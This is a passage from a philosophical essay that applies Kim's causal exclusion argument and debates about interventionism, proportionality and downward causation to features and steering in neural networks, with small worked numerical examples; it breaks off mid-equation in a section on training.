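Closure implies that $B$ has a sufficient physical cause, and $P$ is the obvious candidate. If $M$ also caused $B$, the movement and every other movement that anyone decides to make would have two separate causes, which would be systematic overdetermination. Kim concludes that $M$ does not cause $B$ unless $M$ and $P$ are the same thing.

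Overdetermination does happen occasionally, as when two members of a firing squad both hit the victim. But each bullet reaches the victim independently, whereas the decision can affect the arm only through the brain. Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, quotes Kim asking what entitles $M$ to "a free ride on the causal chain" that runs from $P$.

Now let $M$ be the Golden Gate Bridge feature at a high value, $P$ the activations that give it that value, and $B$ the activations in the next layer. Supervenience holds because the feature's value is calculated from the activations. Distinctness seems to hold too, since activations of 3 and 4 gave the two-unit feature the same value as activations of 5 and 2.5. Closure is more secure than for the brain, because anyone with the weights can recompute each later activation from the earlier ones. Steering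 the model doesn't refute the argument, because the experimenter raised the feature by changing activations, and a follower of Kim will attribute the result to those activations.

Some philosophers try to avoid the exclusion argument by questioning supervenience. Gebharter (2024) examines whether exclusion still follows if the mental depends on the physical less strictly than philosophers usually assume. That might help with the mind, but it can't help with a feature that is a weighted sum of activations, because the activations always determine the sum.

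According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, Kim's argument may also extend to sociology, economics, geology and biology. It seems to apply to neurons too. A neuron's activation is a number that a computer chip stores as electrical states, and different chips can store the same number differently. These states are sufficient for whatever the chip does next. Anyone who uses the argument to favour neurons over features therefore has to explain why it doesn't also favour transistors over neurons.

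### What an experimenter should hold fixed

Several philosophers hoped to answer Kim with interventionism, which counts someone's decision as a cause if changing it changes what the arm does. Baumgartner showed that Woodward's original definitions imply that the decision is not a cause. By the same reasoning, an intervention that tests whether a feature causes the network's answer must be independent of every cause of the answer that is not on a path through the feature. The activations that compose the feature are such a cause, because the feature doesn't cause them. (This distinction between composing and causing is central to Craver and Bechtel's account of downward causation.) But every change to the feature changes some activation, so nobody can intervene on the feature in Woodward's sense, and his definitions imply that it causes nothing.

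This version of the argument assumes less than Kim's. The activations need only be among the causes of the answer, not sufficient for it, and the argument doesn't rule out overdetermination, which interventionism allows. Baumgartner describes a neuron that makes two others fire, either of which is enough to make a fourth fire. An experimenter could hold one of the two middle neurons silent and vary the other, and so find that each is a cause. No one can separate a feature from its activations in this way. Gebharter reaches a similar result using causal Bayes nets, causal models that assign probabilities to the values of their variables. As *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) notes, interventionism is founded on these models, so the result looks like a serious problem for interventionist replies to Kim.

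Leaving the activations out of the model doesn't help, because Woodward's definition of an intervention covers all the causes of $Y$, including those the model omits. If it covered only the variables in the model, someone who set a barometer's needle to match the air pressure could leave the pressure out and conclude that barometers cause storms.

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that exclusion arguments use the wrong test because they depend on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. It is impossible to raise a feature while holding its activations fixed, so such an experiment can't provide evidence against the feature's causal role.

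Ordinary research practice supports him. Nobody tests the effect of total cholesterol by holding LDL and HDL fixed while the total changes. Similarly, the treatment in a drug trial can be described as "taking the pill" or by the pill's exact chemistry. Researchers can't change whether a patient takes the pill without also changing which chemicals the patient takes in, but they don't conclude that taking the pill has no effect.

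Woodward therefore amended his definitions. Baumgartner reconstructs the new version in detail. As before, an intervention on $X$ must determine the value of $X$ and override its usual causes. The two changes concern the other paths to $Y$:

- The intervention may affect $Y$ through $X$, or through variables on which $X$ supervenes or in terms of which someone has defined $X$, but by no other path.
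- It must be independent of all other causes of $Y$, apart from those on one of these permitted paths.

When testing whether $X$ causes $Y$, an experimenter now lets the variables that realise $X$ or $Y$ change, but still holds fixed any other variable that is not on the path from $X$ to $Y$.

The amended definition still excludes badly designed experiments. In the worked network, on the input $(1,1,0,1)$, changing $h_1$ from 0 to 1 sets $B_1$ to 0 and changes the answer from no to yes. The original definition rules out this change as an intervention on $B_1$ because $h_1$ is itself a cause of the answer, whereas the amended one allows it because $h_1$ belongs to the realisation of $B_1$. If the experimenter also changes $h_4$ from 1 to 0, the answer stays at no, and $B_1$ appears to have no effect. But neither definition counts this combined change as an intervention on $B_1$, because $h_4$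 belongs to the realisation of $B_2$.

### Two diagrams with the same predictions

The amendment makes it possible to intervene on a feature, but Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, objects that such an intervention can't show that the feature causes anything. Changing the feature changes the activations at the same time, and either change might cause what follows.

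He compares two causal diagrams. In both, the experimenter's action affects the feature and the activations, and the activations affect the next layer. In one diagram the feature also affects the next layer, while in the other it is epiphenomenal, meaning it has no effects. The diagrams give different predictions only if someone changes the feature while holding its activations fixed, which is impossible. So every possible experiment has the same result under both.

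The amended theory nevertheless always chooses the diagram with the extra arrow. Baumgartner thinks this choice may be either a claim that no epiphenomenal features exist, which assumes that Kim is wrong, or a convention for drawing diagrams. If it is a convention, one could just as well draw as few arrows as possible, and the feature would lose its arrow.

Baumgartner also thinks that Woodward's examples from ordinary research prove less than they seem to. Total cholesterol is just the sum of its parts, and medical researchers assume that a pill works through its chemistry, so they have only one causal path to consider. But some non-reductive physicalists believe that a mental property has causal powers beyond those of the brain state that realises it. If so, there may be two paths from the experimenter's action to the effect, and a careful experimenter would want to separate them.

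Even the diagram with the extra arrow gives the feature very little independence. Baumgartner shows that a high-level cause acts directly only on the first low-level variable outside its own realisation. If a feature is in layer 10 of a network where each layer takes input only from the previous one, its arrow can reach only layer 11. Once the activations of layer 11 are fixed, changing the feature has no effect on later layers, and its influence on the output is the same as its neurons' influence.

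Woodward answers that the two diagrams describe the same causal structure. On his theory, they could differ causally only if they differed in what someone could bring about by intervening, and they do not. Asking which diagram is the true one is therefore like asking whether a distance is really in miles or in kilometres.

This answer is consistent, but if no possible experiment distinguishes the diagrams, no experiment can show that a mental property or a feature adds anything to what its realisation does. Baumgartner is right that non-reductive physicalists who hoped for experimental evidence of such an addition can't get it.

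For features, though, the loss seems small. A feature that is a direction in activation space is like total cholesterol, since its value is a weighted sum of its components. Baumgartner accepts that claims about total cholesterol and claims about its two components describe the same mechanism in different amounts of detail, and that neither can confound a test of the other. The same should hold for the feature and its neurons. Many patterns of neuron activation can give the feature the same value, but that kind of distinctness doesn't make the feature and the neurons rival causes. Only someone who thinks that the network's concept of a bridge acts on the neurons *in addition to* the direction in their activations needs an experiment to separate the two.

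A more practical problem is that the amended definition is too broad. It requires only that *some* intervention on $X$ would change $Y$. Total cholesterol therefore counts as a cause of heart disease, despite its faults, because some ways of raising it change the risk. We can make equally bad variables for the network. Let $S$ be the sum of $h_1$ and a neuron connected to nothing. Raising $S$ through $h_1$ can change the answer, so $S$ counts as a cause of the answer, even though raising it through the unconnected neuron has no effect. We need a further condition to distinguish $B_1$ from $S$.

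### How much detail a cause should have

The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect. In his example, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red things, and she pecks at a scarlet target. Yablo holds that the target's being red caused her to peck and that its being scarlet did not. "Scarlet" is too specific, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red. "Coloured" would be too broad, because she doesn't peck at blue things.

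Many philosophers think it is too strong to say that the scarlet colour was not a cause. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober consider a function that gives $Y = 6$ both when $X = 3$ and when $X = 22$. If $X$ is 3, this seems to have caused $Y$ to be 6, even though 22 would have given the same result. Thomas Bontly suggests that proportionality is a feature of how people use language, not of causation itself.

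In The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Woodward accepts Shapiro and Sober's point and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. He distinguishes causal claims that are false because they imply a dependence that doesn't exist, such as "any coloured target makes Sophie peck", from true claims that omit a dependence that does. "The scarlet colour made her peck" is true but omits how she responds to other shades of red. Other things being equal, a claim that omits less is better. The only set of experiments Woodward knows of on whether people judge causes this way, by Lien and Cheng in 2000, found that considerations like proportionality had a strong influence.

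List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn Yablo's idea into a definition. For them, $F$ makes a difference to $G$ if both of these hold in all relevantly similar situations:

$$F \text{ is present} \Rightarrow G \text{ is present}, \qquad F \text{ is absent} \Rightarrow G \text{ is absent}$$

Suppose a drug cures patients at doses of 150 mg or more but not at lower doses, and someone recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. The fact that the dose was at least 150 mg made the difference. "More than 50 mg" fails the first condition, because a patient who takes 100 mg does not recover. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because a patient who takes 200 mg also recovers.

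The same definition applies to the brain. List and Menzies use an experiment by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded single neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. A computer program could predict from the neurons' firing rates which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5 per cent accuracy. Many different sequences of firing give the same rate. If any of these sequences would have led to the same reach, the monkey's intention made the difference, rather than the exact sequence. The recordings make this plausible but don't establish it, because nobody replaced one sequence with another to see whether the reach stayed the same.

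### When a high-level cause makes the difference

Kim's argument relies on a rule about when one cause excludes another. Weslake, in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, distinguishes two versions. On the first, if a low-level state is *sufficient* for an effect, nothing distinct that supervenes on that state can cause the effect. On the second, the state and something distinct that supervenes on it can't both be *causes* of the effect. List and Menzies argue that the first version is false if causes are difference-makers. For example, a target's being red makes the difference to whether Sophie pecks, even though its being scarlet is sufficient to make her peck.

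List and Menzies then prove that the second version is true of some systems and false of others. Suppose that $M$ makes a difference to $B$ and that $N$ is the state that realises $M$ on this occasion. Whenever $N$ is present in the relevant situations, $M$ is present, and therefore so is $B$. $N$ thus meets the first condition for making a difference. It fails the second if $B$ still occurs in some of the most similar situations without $N$. Since $B$ is absent from any of these situations that also lack $M$, $N$ fails exactly when another state realises $M$ in some of them and $B$ still occurs there. List and Menzies call the causal relation between $M$ and $B$ in such cases realisation-insensitive.

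The worked network is a simple case. On the input $(1,0,0,0)$, the members of the first pair are unequal and those of the second are equal, and the answer is no. The cause might be the exact state of the two neurons, $(h_1,h_2) = (1,0)$, or it might be that $B_1 = 0$. With inputs of 0 and 1, these are all the possibilities:

| First pair of inputs | $(h_1,h_2)$ | $B_1$ | Answer if the second pair is equal | Answer if the second pair is unequal |
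|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$ | $(0,0)$ | 1 | yes | no |
| $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | 0 | no | yes |
| $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ | 0 | no | yes |

The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ activate different neurons, but the answers in the last two rows are the same. When the second pair is equal, the answer is no if $B_1$ is 0 and yes if $B_1$ is 1, so $B_1$ makes the difference. The exact state $(1,0)$ does not make the difference, because the answer would also have been no if $h_2$ had been active instead of $h_1$. We can tell this from the table, whereas the monkey experiment left this kind of question open.

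The result depends on which alternatives we consider. If the only alternative to $(1,0)$ were $(0,0)$, the exact state would also pass the test. List and Menzies accept that the choice of alternatives varies with context. They argue that in sciences such as psychology, people normally expect a causal claim to hold despite small changes in how the cause is realised.

List and Menzies describe a case like this as downwards exclusion, in which the high-level cause excludes the low-level one. But the neurons still seem to affect the answer, since changing them from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ changes it. The yes-or-no property of being in exactly the state $(1,0)$ fails the test, but the pair of neurons, treated as a variable with three values, is still a cause of the answer by Woodward's definition. On his graded view, "$(1,0)$ caused the answer" is true but leaves out that $(0,1)$ would have had the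 same effect. This seems the better description, and Woodward (2014), in *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, defends a treatment that differs in some respects from List and Menzies's.

Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, thinks that interventionism is the right way to answer Kim but that Woodward, List and Menzies are all wrong to bring in multiple realisation. Shapiro has a point, because the reply about what to hold fixed would work even if each value of a feature had only one realisation. But that reply can't explain why $B_1$ can be a *better* cause to cite than the exact activations, and multiple realisation can.

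### When the exact activations matter

The high-level property isn't always the one that makes the difference. In another version of List and Menzies's example, the pigeon has learned to peck only at crimson things. Crimson rather than red then makes the difference to whether it pecks, because the pigeon ignores other shades of red.

We can produce the same situation in the network by adding one neuron, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)$, which is active only when $x_1$ is greater than $x_2$. The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both give $B_1 = 0$, but $z$ is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. We can predict $z$ from $h_1$, but not from the fact that the pair is unequal. So $h_1$ is the better cause of $z$, although $B_1$ is still the better cause of the network's answer. Whether a feature is a good cause therefore depends on the effect in question.

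The result also depends on the range of inputs. If $x_2$ were never greater than $x_1$, the state $(0,1)$ would never occur, and $h_1$ and $z$ would both be 1 for unequal pairs and 0 for equal pairs. Both $B_1$ and $h_1$ would then make a difference to $z$, and neither would exclude the other. List and Menzies show that the second version of the exclusion principle is false in cases of this kind.

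Even for the network's own answer, $B_1$ is the better cause only within limits. Suppose that the gap between the second pair of inputs is 1. If the first pair is $(1,0)$, then $h_1 = 1$ and the answer is yes. If the first pair is $(200,0)$, then $h_1 = 200$ and the output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(199 - 0.99 \times 201) = 0.01$$

so the answer is no. $B_1$ is 0 in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. To explain why the network gets the second case wrong, we have to mention the size of $h_1$. The same feature can be the right explanation of a network's normal behaviour and the wrong explanation of its errors.

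### Causes or useful descriptions

Philosophers still disagree about whether any of this shows that high-level causes exist, or only that high-level explanations are useful. Beebee is confident that some defence of high-level causes succeeds, and thinks it is most likely Woodward's, which treats causes as difference-makers. Kim would reject that starting point because he thought of causation as production, in which a cause generates its effect, and considered this a stronger relation than making a difference.

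List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what production is. If it means only that the cause guarantees the effect, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill would wrongly count as a cause of his not becoming pregnant. Kim could instead say that a cause must pass on energy, as some theories of causation require. But the energy in a computer is in its electrical circuits, and a neuron's activation is a number that those circuits store. In this sense, the neurons don't produce effects any more than the feature does.

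If causes are difference-makers, the claim that $B_1$ causes the answer is a factual claim and not just a useful way of talking. It could have been false, and similar claims about other variables are false. Changing the idle variable $D_1$ in the alternative circuit has no effect on that circuit's output, and whether raising $S$ changes the answer depends on which neuron someone uses to raise it. The weights determine that $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have the same effect on the answer. Interventions can't show that $B_1$ contributes something that its neurons do not, but a researcher can say that a feature drives a network's behaviour without claiming this.

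The argument for usefulness alone is stronger when it concerns the choice of variables. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that interventionism puts no effective limits on which variables an explanation may use. As a result, it either gives no reason to prefer high-level explanations or goes too far in their favour. In this network, it could go too far. Let $E$ be 1 if exactly one of the two pairs is unequal, and 0 otherwise. For all sixteen inputs, the answer is no when $E$ is 1 and yes when $E$ is 0. $B_1$ alone doesn't determine the answer, because its effect depends on the second pair. $E$ is therefore the better cause by the standard of proportionality, but it does little more than restate the answer. $B_1$ is more informative because it picks out an earlier step that an experimenter can change separately from $B_2$,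 which proportionality doesn't take into account.

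## How a feature's effects pass through the network

A feature can affect a network's answer only by way of later neurons. In a small example, we can follow every step by hand.

### One steering edit, step by step

Take a layer with two units whose activations are $x = (1, 0)$, and a feature with the direction $d = (0.6, 0.8)$. The feature's value is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.6$. An experimenter steers with a strength of 2 by adding twice the direction to the activations:

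$$x' = x + 2d = (1 + 1.2,\ 0 + 1.6) = (2.2,\ 1.6)$$

The feature's value is now $0.6 \times 2.2 + 0.8 \times 1.6 = 2.6$. It has risen by 2 because the direction has length 1 ($0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$).

A neuron in the next layer has the weights $(1, -1)$, so it subtracts the second activation from the first and applies ReLU. Before the edit, its activation was $1 - 0 = 1$. After the edit, it is $2.2 - 1.6 = 0.6$. (Real models also rescale the activations before a layer uses them, a step called normalisation, which we can ignore for now.)

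*Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes a language model in the same terms: the weighted influence of the nodes in one layer determines the values of the nodes in the next. Steering changes the numbers that go into this calculation and leaves the calculation alone. What the edit does to a later neuron therefore depends on that neuron's weights:

| Weights of the later neuron | Before the edit | After the edit | Change |
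|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, -1)$ | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 3.8 | +2.8 |
| $(0.8, -0.6)$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

An edit along $d$ changes a neuron's sum before ReLU by the strength of the edit times $w \cdot d$, where $w$ is the neuron's weights and $w \cdot d$ is the total of each weight times the matching entry of $d$. For the first neuron, $w \cdot d = 0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$, so an edit of strength 2 lowers the sum by 0.4. At a strength of 5, the sum reaches zero, and steering harder has no further effect on the neuron's output because ReLU turns negative sums into zero. The last neuron's weights are at right angles to $d$, so steering along $d$ doesn't affect it.

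We can calculate the first neuron's fall of 0.4 from the units or from the feature. Using the units, we add 1.2 because the first unit rose by 1.2, and subtract 1.6 because the second rose by 1.6. Using the feature, we subtract 0.4 because its value rose by 2 and each increase of 1 lowers the neuron by 0.2. Both calculations describe the same fall. If the feature had an effect beyond those of its units, we would have to subtract 0.4 twice, and the neuron would be at 0.2 instead of 0.6.

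### Composition, causation and translation

The claim that a feature "controls" neurons can run together three different relations.

After the edit, the activations $(2.2, 1.6)$ compose the feature's value of 2.6. The value changed at the same moment as the activations, without any process leading from the activations to the value.

The same activations cause the later neuron to have the value 0.6. This causal process runs only from the earlier layer to the later neuron. If the experimenter overwrites the later neuron with a 5, the earlier layer stays at $(2.2, 1.6)$. The high-level claim that raising the feature lowered the later neuron describes an effect over the same period, also from earlier to later.

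The alignment map only translates the network's activations into the values of high-level variables. Suppose a high-level model has a variable called Bridge, which is 1 when the feature's value is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. After the edit, Bridge is 1. A researcher who moves the threshold from 2 to 3 changes Bridge to 0 without changing any activation, so the map can't be a causal arrow in the network. The threshold still matters because the high-level model may predict the network's behaviour with one threshold but not the other.

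Changing a feature always changes some of the units that compose it, so it's easy to mistake composition for causation. By the bare interventionist test, the feature would cause its own units, and the units would cause the feature. To avoid this result, interventionists must also require that a cause and its effect be distinct, as most theories of causation already do. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause the speaker to say its first half.

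### Why wholes seem to act on their parts

Lewis's example appears in Craver and Bechtel's *Top-down causation without top-down causes* (2007). They argue that the familiar cases of wholes acting on parts combine two ordinary relations: causation, which stays within a level, and composition, which connects levels. They call the combination a mechanistically mediated effect.

For Craver and Bechtel, one thing is at a lower level than another only if it is a working part of it. When a virus kills a general, something tiny affects something large, but the virus is not part of her, so this is ordinary causation within a level or between unrelated things. Her heart, however, is part of her. If it stops, her other tissues no longer get oxygen, and they stop working. Each of these events causes the next, but her death is not a further effect, because it consists of enough of her tissues having stopped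 working.

Their most persuasive top-down case is a man called Hal, whose muscle cells use more glucose after he starts to play tennis. His activity as a whole seems to have changed the chemistry of his cells. In outline, nerve signals make his muscle cells break down ATP, the molecule that supplies their energy, into ADP, and the extra ADP allows a chain of reactions that uses up glucose. The nerve signals are part of playing tennis, so it is true that tennis changed his cells. But each causal step leads from one event among the parts to a later event among the parts.

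The same analysis fits a sentence like "the model was talking about the bridge, so this neuron in layer 30 became active". Talking about the bridge consists partly of certain activations in layer 20, and these cause the activation in layer 30.

Craver and Bechtel give two more reasons not to treat composition as a kind of causation. The first is that if the units caused the feature's value and the feature caused the units' activations at the same instant, each would have to exist before the other. The second is that causation usually runs one way. The sun's height determines a shadow's length, but altering the shadow doesn't move the sun. The dependence between a feature and its units runs both ways, since changing the feature always changes some of its units, and changing any one of its units on its own changes the feature. They admit that neither reason is decisive, since someone could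 adopt a looser notion of cause. In the steering example, though, using that looser notion wouldn't change the predicted 0.6. Rolls (2021) similarly concludes in *Mind Causality* that processes at different levels of the brain happen at the same time and that causation operates only within levels.

Experiments may also encourage the idea of causation between levels. A neuroscientist may stimulate a brain area and watch the behaviour, or set someone a task and watch the brain area. Both look like tests for a cause. Interpretability researchers do much the same when they steer a feature and read the output, or vary the prompt and record the feature. According to *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion*, Craver and colleagues later recast such experiments as ways to find what lies on the causal path between a phenomenon's input and its output. On this account, the prompt affects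 the feature and the feature affects the answer, and neither experiment involves a whole acting on its parts.

### What downward causation would look like

A stone that breaks a window also breaks bonds between molecules in the glass, and hardly anyone objects to saying that the stone caused those bonds to break. *How causal is "circular causality"?* distinguishes this from *reflexive* downward causation, in which a thing affects the constituents that realise it. Evidence for reflexive downward causation in a network would have to be a forward pass (a single run from the input to the probabilities for the next token) in which some later activation took a value that the earlier activations and the weights didn't fix.

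In the example, the later neuron would receive $(2.2, 1.6)$, apply its weights of $(1, -1)$, and produce 0.9 instead of 0.6 because the feature as a whole was high. Anyone with the weights could detect this by redoing the sum. But the program that runs the network calculates each activation using only the formula. Rounding can make results differ slightly when a chip adds the same numbers in a different order, but this gives the feature no influence.

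After the forward pass, the program usually draws the next token at random, using the probabilities that the network has computed. This might seem to leave room for downward causation, because a feature could change the odds without breaking any neuron's rule.

*Toy Models of Top Down Causation* (Kent, 2020) shows what a law of downward causation would be like. It uses a cellular automaton in which patterns called gliders travel along a single row of cells and collide. At the start, chance can flip one cell. Kent tries flipping each of 21 cells near two approaching gliders, one at a time, and three of the flips make the collision produce a particular single glider. He then considers an extra law about whole patterns, which can require a given pair of gliders always to produce a chosen outcome. If the law requires that single glider and chance can flip only those 21 cells, one of the three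 flips has to happen every time, however rare flips were before. The cells still follow the ordinary rule at every later step, but their chances of flipping at the start now depend on the gliders.

A language model draws its next token using only the computed probabilities and a random number. The bridge feature can therefore affect the draw only by changing the probabilities, which it does through the later layers. Under a law like Kent's, the model might instead give "bridge" a probability of 30 per cent and still produce it half the time whenever the feature was high.

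### Ellis, Rovelli and the role of context

Most defenders of top-down causation don't claim that low-level rules ever fail, so the argument so far doesn't refute them. The physicist George Ellis has long defended the idea. In *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers*, Ellis and Drossel (2019) argue that programs, which are abstract, determine which electrons flow through a computer's transistors. Their evidence is that the currents change when the same hardware runs a different program. *Quantum physics, digital computers, and life from a holistic perspective* (2024) repeats the claim that algorithms and data shape what happens at the quantum level.

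Loading a different program into a computer changes the currents in its chip, and so does loading different weights for a neural network. A loaded program is a pattern of physical states in the computer's memory, so replacing the program replaces those states. Comparing the currents under two programs therefore means comparing two machines that already differ at the low level.

The physicist Carlo Rovelli argues that there is never a difference in context without a difference in the microphysics, in an email exchange that Ellis (2020) prints in edited form in *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain*. Rovelli imagines two planets where people play chess by slightly different rules. On one of them, a player may castle after moving the king. The games go differently, apparently because of something as abstract as a rule. But the players must remember different rules, so their synapses differ.

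Ellis replies that whether Rovelli's argument holds depends on how the length of the process, $\delta t$, compares with the time the underlying structures take to change, $\delta T$. When $\delta t$ is much shorter than $\delta T$, he accepts that the low-level state determines the outcome. He rejects this when $\delta t$ is at least as long as $\delta T$, because the brain then takes in new information, learns from it and is subject to chance.

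A forward pass counts as a short period, because the weights don't change while it runs. So even by Ellis's own criterion, the low-level state determines what happens in the steering experiment. His case has to depend on longer periods, in which a model reads new text or is trained.

Over those periods, Ellis is right that a system's initial state doesn't determine its future, because other things keep affecting it. Rovelli agrees and says that the description must then include particles outside the person's body, though it remains a low-level description. Ellis objects that even a description of the whole universe would not be enough, partly because of quantum chance and partly because of multiple realisability, meaning that many different changes to the synapses could store the same memory. But multiple realisability shows only that "she learned that there was a pandemic" doesn't determine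 how her synapses changed. The exact signals that reached her and the exact state of her brain might still determine it, or at least the odds. Similarly, a vast number of activation patterns in a network are compatible with "the prompt mentions a bridge", but the exact tokens and weights determine a single pattern.

Ellis also says that no one could derive the link between smoking and cancer from microphysics, even in principle, because neither concept can be expressed in its terms. Rovelli answers that "smoking" stands for a large set of microscopic states, many of which evolve into states in the set we call "a person with cancer". An alignment map groups a network's low-level states in the same way. The neuron-level model has no term for bridges, but anyone with the map can work out the high-level result from that model.

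Ellis lists several types of downward causation. In some, a structure limits what its contents can do, as a cylinder confines a gas or blood vessels channel the blood. In others, a gate controls what passes, or a thermostat corrects departures from a goal. Further types involve creating, removing or selecting lower-level parts, and sometimes selecting the goals themselves. A network's weights resemble the blood vessels, because they determine how strongly each activation affects the next layer. But weights aren't made of activations, just as a cylinder isn't made of gas, so in these cases one thing constrains another, which is ordinary causation by Craver and Bechtel's standard. Selection fits Ellis's purpose best, and its counterpart in a network is training.

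### When different parts do the same job

*Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (Auletta, Ellis and Jaeger, 2007) defends a more specific claim with an example from bacteria. *E. coli* and *B. subtilis* have different versions of RNase P, an enzyme that cuts certain RNA molecules into their finished form. The versions differ in shape and in several chemical properties. Yet when researchers swapped them, each worked in the other species, at least under standard growth conditions.

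Auletta and colleagues take the swap as a sign that the cell controls its parts by their function, regardless of their chemical details. All the processes that produce the outcome the cell needs form a functional equivalence class. The controlling system compares the outcome with a built-in goal and sends a signal if they differ. They argue that the class itself, which is abstract, is the effective cause, because any of its members would meet the goal.

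An interchange intervention tests a network in much the same way. In the network that compares two pairs, the states $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ of the first two neurons form an equivalence class. Swapping one for the other leaves the answer unchanged because of the weights of the later neurons, and no higher-level controller is involved. A successful swap therefore shows that two states have the same effect, as we would expect without downward causation.

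The biological evidence has the same limitation. Auletta and colleagues acknowledge that both versions of the enzyme share a core inherited from a common ancestor, so they can't rule out a reductionist explanation. They propose a stricter test, replacing a protein with a structurally unrelated RNA molecule that does the same job. But the two molecules would still share a molecular effect, such as cutting another molecule at the right place, and the rest of the cell could respond to that effect.

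They also concede that nothing acts dynamically from one level on another. On their account, a top-down cause works only through ordinary lower-level causes, by limiting what is possible at that level, so there is little disagreement about the mechanism. If they are claiming that the class explains the outcome better than any one member does, List and Menzies's test for difference-making supports them whenever the effect is the same for every member. If they mean that the class acts on its members, the swap gives no reason to believe it.

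### What noise and sensitivity add

In *Beyond Mechanism*, Potter and Mitchell (2025) discuss optogenetics, a technique for switching neurons on and off with light. When switching on a group of neurons makes a mouse eat, researchers often write that the neurons "drive" eating. Potter and Mitchell object that this leaves out most of the explanation, because a neuron's effect depends on the connections and current state of the neurons that receive its signals. They use Peter Tse's term "criteria" for the conditions under which a receiving neuron fires.

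The table of later neurons supports Potter and Mitchell. The same edit lowered one neuron, raised another and left a third alone, so "the feature drives the behaviour" is incomplete unless we take the receiving weights for granted. But the weights are already part of the low-level model, so including them adds low-level causes and no downward ones. They also emphasise that the brain can change its neurons' criteria within milliseconds. Attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, does something similar in a language model. It uses existing activations to calculate how much each earlier token should count.

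Their examples include the electric field that many neurons produce together, which affects how easily each of them fires. Normalisation is probably the closest equivalent in a language model. In a simple version, the model divides every activation by the Euclidean length of the whole list. For $(2.2, 1.6)$ the length is about 2.72, so the new values are about $(0.81, 0.59)$. Each new value depends on a property of the whole list. But the model computes the length from the old list and uses it to produce a new one, so the whole does not affect its own parts.

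Neurons are noisy, so the low-level details at one moment don't fully determine what happens next. Potter and Mitchell also argue that this "causal slack", a phrase they take from Ellis, leaves room for the system's organisation to affect the outcome. *Naturalising Agent Causation* (Potter and Mitchell, 2022) includes low-level indeterminacy among eight criteria for an organism to count as a cause in its own right. A forward pass has no such slack. The random draw of a token does leave the outcome open, but it doesn't follow that anything else decides it. The feature would have more influence than its neurons give it only if the draws departed from the computed probabilities, as in Kent's model.

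In the stronger part of their case, Potter and Mitchell point out that many neurons respond to a broad pattern, such as the rate of incoming signals, and not to its exact details, so many changes in the details make no difference. This doesn't require noise, since the network that compares two pairs has the same property and is completely deterministic.

They also separate two meanings of "top-down". In the functional sense, brain regions that deal with goals influence regions that deal with particular actions. In the other sense, which they call more controversial, the mental level acts on the neurons beneath it. *Whole-to-parts causation mechanism*, which defends causation from wholes to parts, makes a similar distinction and leaves open how a whole could have any non-redundant power over its parts. Functional top-down influence doesn't raise this problem, because one set of neurons affects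 a different set. Language models also have this kind of influence, through the text they write.

### Text that the model reads back

Within one forward pass, a feature in layer 20 can't affect layer 1. But it can affect layer 1 in the next pass by changing which token the model generates, because the model then processes that token from layer 1 upwards.

A hypothetical model writes "bridge" when the feature's value is at least 2 and "fog" otherwise. Reading "fog" gives the two units the activations $(1, 0)$ and the feature a value of 0.6. Reading "bridge" gives them $(3, 4)$ and the feature a value of 5. Without steering, a model that has just read "fog" will keep writing "fog" indefinitely. If an experimenter steers with a strength of 2 during a single pass, the feature's value rises to 2.6 and the model writes "bridge". In the next pass, the model reads "bridge" and the feature's value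 is 5, so the model keeps writing "bridge" indefinitely with no further steering.

Someone watching could easily say that the topic of the conversation has taken hold of the neurons. It looks like a circle in which the feature determines the text and the text determines the feature. The circle disappears once we give each pass its own variables, with $F$ for the feature and $T$ for the token that the model writes:

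$$F_1 \rightarrow T_1 \rightarrow F_2 \rightarrow T_2 \rightarrow \dots$$

Every arrow runs from earlier to later. $F_1$ affects the units that will compose $F_2$, but not those that compose $F_1$ itself. The text the model produces isn't at a higher level than its input, either. *Words as Difference Makers* notes that an image classifier takes in pixels and outputs concepts, whereas a language model's input and output are both tokens.

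This loop is also the best place in a language model to look for the feedback control that Auletta and colleagues describe. A model asked to write a 100-word summary might count the words in its first draft, find too many and write a shorter one. The goal would be in the prompt, whose tokens come before the draft, and the comparison of the word count with the goal would consist of activations that come before the correction. The same holds for Ellis's argument that a brain keeps receiving new data. Anyone who knows the prompt, the weights and the random numbers can recompute all the text the model produces until a user replies, and the causal model then has to include the reply.

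A defender can still correctly say that the written token, rather than the particular pattern of activations that led to it, makes the difference to the first layer of the next pass. That layer receives only the token, so any pattern that led to "bridge" has exactly the same effect there. This is less true of later layers, because attention lets them use activations from earlier positions in the text, where details of the pattern may survive.

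### Training that selected the weights

Training is probably the best candidate that defenders of downward causation have. Ellis classes learning in neural networks as adaptive selection, the same type of downward causation he sees in Darwinian evolution.

A single training step shows how a network's output can affect its individual weights. The later neuron with weights $(1, -1)$ has an activation of 1 on the input $(1, 0)$. Suppose it is the output neuron and the correct output is 0. A common rule changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the activation that the weight multiplies:

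$$w_i' = w_i - 0.5 \times (\text{output} - \text{target}) \times x_i$$

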